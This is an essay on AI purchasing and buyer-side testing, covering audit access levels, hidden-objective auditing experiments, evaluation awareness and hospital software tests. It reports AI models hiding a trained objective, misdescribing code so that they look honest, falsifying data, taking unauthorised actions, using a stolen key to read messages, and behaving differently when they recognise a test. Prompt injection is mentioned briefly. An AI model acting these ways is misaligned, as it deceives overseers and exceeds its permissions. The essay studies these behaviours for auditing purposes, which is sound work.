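Real hospitals know each other, and a well-known teaching hospital may be willing to test first for the prestige. Results from one hospital also apply only imperfectly to another, which has different patients and doctors. That gives each hospital more reason to run its own test but makes a shared result less valuable. If one result did serve them all, 20 hospitals splitting the cost of one test would pay $2,000 each.

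A small customer that tests a model and finds a fault has little bargaining power. Suppose fixing the fault would cost the developer $5 million and a clinic pays $20,000 a year. It would take 250 such clinics threatening to leave for a year to put that much revenue at stake. Local governments may not be much better placed. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* asks who inside them has the leverage to manage the risks of the AI they buy.

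### The case for purchasing as governance

A large public buyer could solve several of these problems. A national health service that buys for all 20 hospitals keeps the whole benefit of a single test, so it has no reason to wait for another buyer to run one. It also exists to serve the patients who would bear most of the damage, so it has a reason to count the $4 million rather than the $400,000. And a vendor would find it harder to accept losing 20 hospitals than losing one.

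Governments have long used their purchasing this way. *Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes* (McCrudden, 2004) calls the practice of attaching social goals to government contracts "linkage". It was popular in Europe and North America in the 19th century, especially for labour standards and unemployment, and its use expanded in the 20th. *Linking International Markets and Global Justice* (Dunoff, 2009) describes the US government as the world's largest purchaser and puts states' combined spending at trillions of dollars a year. Supporters think this much money can change what whole industries do. *Public procurement*, a study of governments that try this, says they reward the most responsible companies, which could turn the state from a "price-taker" into a "market-shaper".

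Supporters can add that a legislature may take years to pass an AI law, while an agency can put a new condition into its next contract. A company that has built a safer product to win that contract may find it cheaper to sell the same product to everyone, in which case the condition also protects people the agency never dealt with. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* calls procurement a potential "critical regulatory lever" that researchers and policymakers have overlooked. One obstacle it describes is that, under the rules in place until December 2018, even information technology contracts generally went to the lowest qualifying bidder.

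Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that an agency makes policy whenever it buys a machine-learning system, because the design settles questions such as which mistakes matter more. Their opening example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. A challenge reached the state's supreme court without anyone establishing how the software took account of gender, and they found no evidence that the state had ever deliberated about this. They also cite a study of six algorithmic programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states, in which only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and details of its development.

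They blame a "procurement mindset", in which agencies treat such systems as ordinary equipment and focus on price, innovation and fair competition between bidders. They want agencies to follow policymaking procedures instead, giving expert reasons, involving the public and keeping a record that others can challenge. They also want shared teams of technical experts, modelled on two that the Obama administration set up, to help agencies that can't afford their own. In the formula, such teams would lower C and raise f.

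This complicates the argument from speed. An agency can act before the legislature partly because a contract skips the public debate that a law or regulation would involve, and Mulligan and Bamberger object to this lack of debate. McCrudden's *Buying Social Justice* records other objections from economists, who tend to call linkage inefficient, and from lawyers, who worry about free competition and international trade law.

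### How well the argument fits the AI market

A developer usually serves the same model to many customers, so if a large buyer persuades it to fix a fault in the model itself, the other customers get the fix too. But a developer or vendor can often satisfy the buyer more cheaply with measures that don't help anyone else, such as adding a filter for that buyer alone or promising to store the buyer's data in a particular country.

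The government's total spending can also overstate its influence over AI developers. It spends its trillions on roads, medicines and weapons as well as software, and a developer cares about how much of its own sales come from the government. If meeting a safety condition costs more than the contract brings in, the developer can decline to bid. Because only a few companies can supply the most capable models, a strict agency might receive no acceptable offers. Large buyers may also want fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

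*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers some evidence from inside the industry. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that "market-like forces" can spread safe practices from one developer to another. His main example is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and he says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He adds that a similar dynamic "sometimes" occurs with customers. He has an obvious interest in this account, since it implies that his company's success improves everyone's safety, but even he gives customers a fairly small part in it.

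### Models that no customer can refuse

All of this concerns models that developers offer for sale. Developers also run models they haven't released, and these may be their most dangerous ones.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The sources said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than anything they sell and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills also reported that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said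 it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic had already disclosed one such model. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, then the company's top model, and that Anthropic did not plan to release it.

Safety incidents have also occurred in testing, under conditions that an ordinary customer would never see. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the models were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of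 a test. A hospital that tested the version on sale, with its safeguards on, would have learned little about this behaviour.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Most customers couldn't hope to win such large concessions to safety by refusing a product, and Amodei's explanation doesn't mention customers.

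Holding models back has disadvantages too. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delay is probably bad, given the risk of an extreme concentration of power. Delay also prevents outside buyers from testing the models. An American executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. But because the deadline depends on general release, it doesn't apply to a model that the developer only uses internally.

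Customers still have some influence over such models, because their payments help fund the research. A large buyer could also return to the 19th-century form of linkage. A contract condition about labour standards covers how the supplier treats its workers, whatever the quality of the goods, and a similar condition could cover how a developer controls the models it runs internally. An acceptance test couldn't show whether the developer complied, so the buyer would need someone with access to the developer's systems to check.

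## Experiments on what outside testers can find

Researchers can measure how much difference access to a developer's systems makes. They plant a fault in a model, give the model to testers who don't know what the fault is, and see who finds it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four teams searched a model for anything worrying. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use during training, and to keep this aim secret. Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, as most buyers would, and did not find it.

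One team's failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. But the result fits an argument other researchers made a year earlier.

### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reviewed existing research, without running new experiments, and argued that an auditor who can only query a model will miss problems that other kinds of access would expose. The table follows their categories, except that it separates fine-tuning (further training on new examples) from access to the internals, because a developer can offer fine-tuning separately, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5.

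| Access | What the tester can do | What this helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Whether the system fails on chosen cases or gives way to hand-written attacks |
| Internals ("white-box") | Read the weights and the calculations behind each answer | Whether the model has knowledge it doesn't reveal, and which unusual inputs make it fail |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on a few examples | Whether a harmful ability is absent or only dormant |
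| Training data and documentation ("outside-the-box") | Read the data, code, methods and the developer's own test results | Where a fault came from, and what the developer's tests left out |

Their first argument against black-box testing is that a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. They add that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

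They use sycophancy to illustrate what access to a model's internals adds. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. An auditor who can only prompt the model can collect answers and look for a pattern, but one with access to the internals can also check whether the model's calculations represent the user's politics at all. If nothing in those calculations distinguishes the two groups, the model probably won't treat them differently, even on questions the auditor never asked.

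Black-box testers also can't separate a model from the filters around it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when one company tested Fable 5 in 2026, the service fell back on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for about 8% of the tasks in the company's index, so the published score was a blend of two models. Another company published two sets of scores, one including the older model's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. The blend may be the right thing for a hospital to measure, because it is what the hospital would be paying for, but it is unclear evidence about Fable 5 itself.

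There is also a respectable case for black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the necessary minimum for an informative audit. It produces concrete evidence about the actual system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and is easy to repeat. It is also less likely to leak a developer's secrets than stronger forms of access. (To address the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues point to secure rooms on the developer's premises and interfaces that let auditors analyse a model without copying it.) But the paper also describes black-box results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, and there is now good reason to doubt that it does.

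### Automated auditors

Human auditing exercises are hard to repeat, because experts are scarce and cannot take part again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the 2025 exercise to AI agents. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which try to translate a model's internal calculations into concepts that people recognise. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic developed the agents on the same model it tested them on.

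A different agent only held conversations, hundreds of them in parallel, and found 7 of 10 behaviours that Anthropic had planted in other models. It found them by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

Access to internals helped less in the largest comparison so far. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

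With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under test continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This still counts as black-box access. None of the tools that used the model's internals did as well. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3% because the model began reporting faults it didn't have.

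One reason is that evidence is useless to a tester who can't interpret it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the known test cases. An interpretability tool gave the agents a good clue by pointing to the format of programming competitions, but they kept asking generic questions about coding and puzzles. AuditBench also had no tool for searching the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier puzzle. These results don't show that a model's internals are unimportant.

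The agent's success depended more on how a fault entered the model than on which tool the agent used. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real fault in a commercial model would resemble.

The 35.5% for plain chat probably best reflects a buyer's position, since many commercial services don't let customers bypass the chat format. But results varied widely by model type. Chat alone exposed one type's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Similarly, a hospital would soon notice a note-writing assistant that flattered every doctor, but might never notice one that changed its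 wording for a single drug.

A buyer's task is also harder than the agent's in one respect. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. A hospital that ended its investigation with ten guesses wouldn't know whether any of them was right.

### When the buyer holds the weights

A buyer that downloads a model's weights can inspect and fine-tune the model, but it doesn't get the training data or the developer's internal test results unless the developer publishes them.

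The weights are especially useful when a vendor has fine-tuned a public model, because the buyer can compare the vendor's version with the original. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two methods. One isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights, and the other exaggerates the differences between the two models' outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the new training much more accurately than agents that relied on prompts.

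Comparison with the public model can't expose a fault that the public model already had. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that faults researchers plant by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to spot than ones that arise gradually in ordinary training.

Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is less informative when its weights are open. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety training. A buyer who finds that an open model refuses to help with a crime therefore learns little about what someone else could do by fine-tuning the same weights.

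### Faults that outsiders found with ordinary access

Outsiders with no special access still find serious problems, sometimes within days. In November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a tempting way to cheat. The model seemed unusually honest, with a cheating rate near zero on most tasks and about 10% overall, while the next best model cheated about three times as often. But some of the apparent honesty was false. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences changed what the code did. Finding this required carefully comparing the descriptions with the code. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

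Security testing also works well from outside. A common attack on AI agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes results from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan's collection of attacks, given 15 attempts per scenario, had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against the previous model. A buyer could run a similar test on its own system if its contract allowed.

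Establishing the most a model can do is much harder. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its own hardest software tasks. METR noticed weaknesses, such as occasional misreadings of subtle instructions, but the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 three months later, it relied mainly on material that ordinary customers don't get, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff.

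### Evaluation awareness

All these tests lose value if a model can tell that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92.

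Newer models sometimes recognise a test and act on that knowledge. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model identified a public test of web research and decrypted its answers. A buyer can prevent this with a hidden test set, but a model may still recognise unfamiliar questions as artificial.

In recent measurements, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, searched Astra's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and OpenAI did the same with replays of its employees' past coding tasks. Anthropic instead used interpretability tools to look for cases in which Claude Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the resulting figures.

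| Model | Setting | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo's deception tests | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, lower effort | Apollo's deception tests | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, same lower effort | Apollo's deception tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | 43% |
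| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's automated audit | 35% |

The two methods aren't comparable, and reading a model's written reasoning can miss awareness that the model doesn't express. Anthropic noted in June that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts the results only if it changes the model's behaviour. To check this, peralice added one sentence to a task, telling the model that it was in a benchmark. Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. If a buyer's test were that obvious, it could understate the rate of cheating in use by a factor of about five, though this result comes from a single artificial task. cheema complains that Anthropic's account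 of Mythos 5.2 leaves out this kind of information, so readers can't tell how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

How much the benefits agency can learn from its 300 clean answers depends on which cases the model recognises as tests. If it recognises a random half and answers those more carefully, only the other 150 count as evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 2%. If it recognises exactly the cases in which it would otherwise misbehave, the clean result is no evidence about that misbehaviour. Anyone who trains a model can also deliberately make it behave differently under test.

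In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because Astra showed high awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse, because a model that believes nothing is real may do things it wouldn't do to a real company. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how much this influenced it.

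Realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks with simulated tools, and Astra voiced awareness of being tested much less often than in Apollo's tests. The rate was still well above the 0.76% in the original work, although several different models had produced that work. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

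A live pilot should do better, because the cases are real. The buyer would need to use the same instructions, accounts and connected tools as in later service, since a system prompt that mentions a pilot could reveal the test. Most buyers can't read a model's full reasoning to check whether it has recognised a test, but they can use peralice's method and run the same cases with and without a sentence announcing one. A large difference in the results would be a warning, but finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

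A pilot can only show what the model does in situations that arise during it. In one replayed task, an employee asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. An assistant that only drafts letters never has such an opportunity, so a clean pilot doesn't show what the assistant would do once the buyer connects it to the payments system. Serious cases were rare even when the model had the opportunity. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 in the 54,218 tasks, and at that rate a pilot of 300 tasks would have about a one-in-six chance of including one.

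## Tests that buyers ran on systems already in use

Since 2009, American hospitals have tested their prescribing software by entering dangerous orders for imaginary patients. This software mostly applies fixed rules and is far simpler than a general-purpose AI model. But each hospital tests the software as its own doctors use it, with the hospital's settings, and researchers have thousands of results to compare.

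### Dangerous orders for imaginary patients

The test comes from the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded in 2000 by large employers and other purchasers of health care. Hospitals buy the software, and employers buy care from the hospitals, so the pressure to test comes from the hospitals' own customers. Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) urges employers to encourage their staff to consider hospitals that meet the group's standard.

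Hospital doctors order drugs through the electronic health record, which should warn them about problems such as an allergy or an overdose. Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) explains how to test these warnings. The hospital downloads 9 to 13 fictional patients and adds them to its live system, or to an exact copy. A clinician who regularly prescribes there then enters a set of orders and writes down every warning that appears. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that produce a correct warning.

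Hospitals run the test themselves and Leapfrog publishes the results, so hospitals have a reason to inflate their scores. Leapfrog makes this harder by giving each hospital a slightly different set of orders and a time limit. It also mixes in harmless orders that shouldn't produce a warning. A hospital that reports too many warnings on these gets no score and must wait 120 days to try again. If a hospital shows some doctors fewer warnings than others, it must report results for the setting with the fewest warnings.

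*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed 8,657 yearly results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. By then the software caught 98.4% of orders for drugs the patient was allergic to, but only 33.2% of orders for drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis. Almost all the test cases came from real incidents in which patients were injured or died. Hospitals volunteered for the test, and Classen and colleagues thought those that didn't take part were probably worse.

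Scores have since risen to about 75%. According to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026), 90% of hospitals met its prescribing standard in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. But the current standard requires hospitals' software to warn about only 60% of common serious errors.

### One product, many different scores

In the 2009–2018 results, customers of the largest EHR vendor averaged 67.4% and customers of the second largest averaged 54.5%. But the choice of vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation in scores between hospitals, and every leading vendor had at least one customer with a perfect score.

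In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) studied Medi-Span, a drug-safety database that hospitals connect to their EHR. They first ran the Leapfrog test on the database alone, with every possible warning switched on, and then looked up the scores of hospitals that used it.

| Type of dangerous order | Medi-Span alone, all warnings on | Average hospital using Medi-Span, 2018 |
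|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
| Two drugs interact | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug is unsafe for the diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug is unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Drug enters the body by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| All types tested | 94% | 65.7% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |

Individual hospitals scored from 24% to 100%. Some of this variation must be luck, because each test contains a limited number of orders. If a test had 50 independent orders, chance would account for roughly a fifth of it. The choice of EHR vendor accounted for about 0.1% of the variation. Co and colleagues attribute most of the differences to how hospitals set the product up, since a hospital can switch off whole categories of warning or raise the dose that triggers one.

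Hospitals often have a good reason to limit warnings, because doctors who see too many start to ignore them. The database's 94% is therefore not a realistic target. Some warnings also depend on information that hospitals don't keep up to date. For example, the software can't warn that a drug would harm a fetus if the record doesn't show the pregnancy. Two of the five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which benefits if people blame hospitals' settings. But the earlier study, which had no vendor staff among its authors, also found wide differences between customers of the same vendor.

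The variation continues even within groups of hospitals that use the same products. In the 2024 test, scores in one group of 17 hospitals ranged from 69% to 93%, and in another group of 16 they ranged from 26% to 89%. This weakens the case for central purchasing. A national health service that tests a product once on behalf of 20 hospitals learns what the product can do, but not what patients at each hospital will get. The same probably applies to a general-purpose model, whose behaviour depends on the instructions, documents and filters that each buyer adds. (Certification has this gap too, because certifiers test health record products before hospitals change the settings.)

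Hospitals beat the database in only one category, orders for a drug by the wrong route. Many hospitals remove the dangerous option from the menu instead of relying on a warning. For example, some let doctors order the cancer drug vincristine only as an injection or infusion into a vein, never into the spine. Medi-Span's owner had left out some of these scenarios because it considered them unlikely, and it is now adding them. So the test led a vendor to improve its product, although this vendor had taken part in the study.

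### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

The people who write a prescribing test know in advance which orders should produce a warning, but a buyer has to wait to see whether a prediction comes true.

Epic, a large American vendor of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. They compared the model's scores with what happened in about 38,500 stays at the university's own health system, Michigan Medicine, between December 2018 and October 2019.

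Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the model scored 0.63, while Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan Medicine's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

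Epic objected that this threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch as many cases as possible. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes Epic's claim that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had counted the same 183 patients against the model because they were only 7% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of them. That could be worthwhile if a check takes two minutes, but probably isn't if it takes an hour. Epic was right that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the choice of threshold doesn't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which covers every possible threshold.

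The better explanation is that the two sides measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician acted on it. The researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that his team and Epic disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis. The Michigan approach seems clearly more useful to a hospital, because an alert has little value once the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

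A second Michigan study found that the model couldn't tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones before treatment began, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Other hospitals got different results, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts the range across outside validations at 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

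### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. This time, the results supported Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86).

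Hospitals still need to check the new version locally. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. Between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients didn't have sepsis. The accuracy figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before the hospital had a blood count. At Michigan these were 30% of all cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of the total.

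It is unclear how much the Michigan studies influenced the revision. The new version fixed several problems that outside researchers had identified, and the timing is consistent with some influence. But if the first study did influence Epic, it did not do so through a refusal to use the product, and bad publicity may have mattered more than any lost sales. Michigan Medicine used the original version for its alerts until it switched to the new one in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their results. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

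The closest thing to a true acceptance test took place at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version of the sepsis prediction model for over five months before the group considered using it, storing its predictions without showing them to clinicians. They then checked the predictions for 198,494 visits against three standard definitions of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

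| Definition, and what it is mainly for | Cases of sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

If the hospitals had set a pass mark of 0.88, the model would have passed under two definitions and failed under the third. So even with a narrow product and excellent data, the buyer has to decide what counts as a correct answer, and that decision can determine whether the model passes. Dutta and colleagues also warned that accuracy in a silent trial doesn't guarantee any benefit to patients.

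### What a buyer can correct from outside

A buyer that finds a fault may not be able to fix it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a public college in Ontario. The college had bought software that builds models to predict which new students won't finish their courses, and advisers contact the students it flags. Staff can see the predictions but can't change the algorithms behind them.

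The researchers couldn't experiment on the college's working model, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records and treated it as sealed. They don't know how closely it matches the original. Their results therefore provide evidence about correction methods, but little about the quality of the vendor's product.

They tried six published methods for making a model's predictions fairer by adjusting them afterwards. One made the predicted success rate nearly equal across groups, but only by flagging about half of all students. A college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to give each adviser 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. Another method nearly closed the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised students who would succeed, but it did so by predicting success for almost everyone. Among students who would not finish, the share wrongly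 marked as on track, and so left off advisers' lists, rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men.

Two methods treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged. They adjusted the predictions in that group's favour, although the model already rated it more highly, and so widened the gap. When the researchers set one of these methods to favour domestic students, the gap in predicted success shrank from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 44% to 50%. Knowing its own students can help a college avoid the worst corrections, but the corrections it does make will mostly move errors from one group to another.

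McConvey and colleagues blame much of this on purchasing contracts that deny the buyer access to the model. That seems only partly right. When groups succeed at different rates, no method can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once, whoever controls the model. The researchers also didn't test any corrections made inside the model, so their study can't show how much better the college would do with full access. The college also used its own definition of success, which counts a transfer to another college as a failure.

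Vendors can give buyers more control, as Epic did when it let hospitals train the new sepsis model on their own records. Buyers of general-purpose models can usually change the instructions and add filters, but these changes can also replace one kind of error with another. Suppose a hospital adds a filter that deletes any allergy it can't match to the recording of the consultation. The filter will remove invented allergies, but also some real ones that the patient mumbled. The hospital would need to count both invented and missing allergies before and after adding it.

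### When the output is text

An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study warned that more complex models might create "insurmountable barriers to local external validation". So far this hasn't happened with sepsis models. The second version of Epic's model is considerably more complex than the first, but hospitals have tested it in much the same way, because they need only the model's scores and a record of which patients developed sepsis.

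Some uses of language models fit this pattern. Dutta and colleagues mention newer sepsis models that use language models to read doctors' and nurses' notes. A hospital could test one of these the same way it would test Epic's, because the output is still a prediction that turns out right or wrong.

An assistant that drafts clinical notes is much harder to test, because nothing that happens later shows whether the note was accurate. At Mass General Brigham, a computer used the records to identify which of the 198,494 visits involved sepsis, and the researchers reviewed only 35 records by hand to verify the method. To check a draft note, a doctor has to compare it with the recording. At the $100 per note assumed in the earlier example, checking 198,494 notes would cost nearly $20 million.

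The hospital can't check the drafts against its own records either. If a doctor signs a draft that contains an invented allergy, the allergy enters the record, and the draft will then match it. The sepsis studies had a milder form of this problem. Wong and colleagues warned that alerts may have prompted doctors to order tests and antibiotics, which were among the criteria the researchers used to identify sepsis, so the model may have looked more accurate than it was. Counting how often doctors edit the drafts would take little work, but it would miss every error that the doctors missed.

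The Leapfrog approach may transfer better. A hospital could ask actors to play patients from scripts. One script could include a penicillin allergy, another a change of dose halfway through the consultation, and a third a serious symptom that the patient mentions only in passing. Other scripts would include no allergies, to test whether the assistant invents one. Marking would be quick because the scripts supply the right answers. As in the Leapfrog test, an ordinary doctor should use the assistant with the hospital's normal settings, and the scripts should change each time so nobody can tune the product to them.

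Such a test would be too small to measure rare failures. By the rule of three, 30 staged consultations without an invented allergy would show only that the rate is probably below 10%. The test would also check only for mistakes that the scriptwriters had thought of, so someone would still have to read the rest of each note. But it could show that a particular hospital's settings cause the assistant to drop allergies or confuse doses, and the hospital could repeat it with little effort. Most hospitals finish the Leapfrog test in less than three hours. Co and colleagues want hospitals to test AI prescribing tools at least once a year. Vendors change their models often, so a hospital should probably also repeat the test after every change it hears about.

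## The Veterans Affairs health record purchase

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has about 170 medical centres and treats some 9 million veterans a year. When it bought a new electronic health record, it had billions of dollars, a written test plan, its own inspectors and scrutiny from Congress's auditors. Few buyers of AI will ever have as many resources. The purchase still went badly, and the inspectors and auditors published enough for outsiders to see where the problems were.

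### The contract and the testing

VA's old record system, VistA, was more than 30 years old, expensive to maintain and poor at exchanging records with other organisations. According to Harris (2026), in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, VA had already abandoned three attempts to modernise it. In June 2017 VA chose the product that the Department of Defense was already installing, so that a person could have one record from military service into old age. The vendor was Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022.

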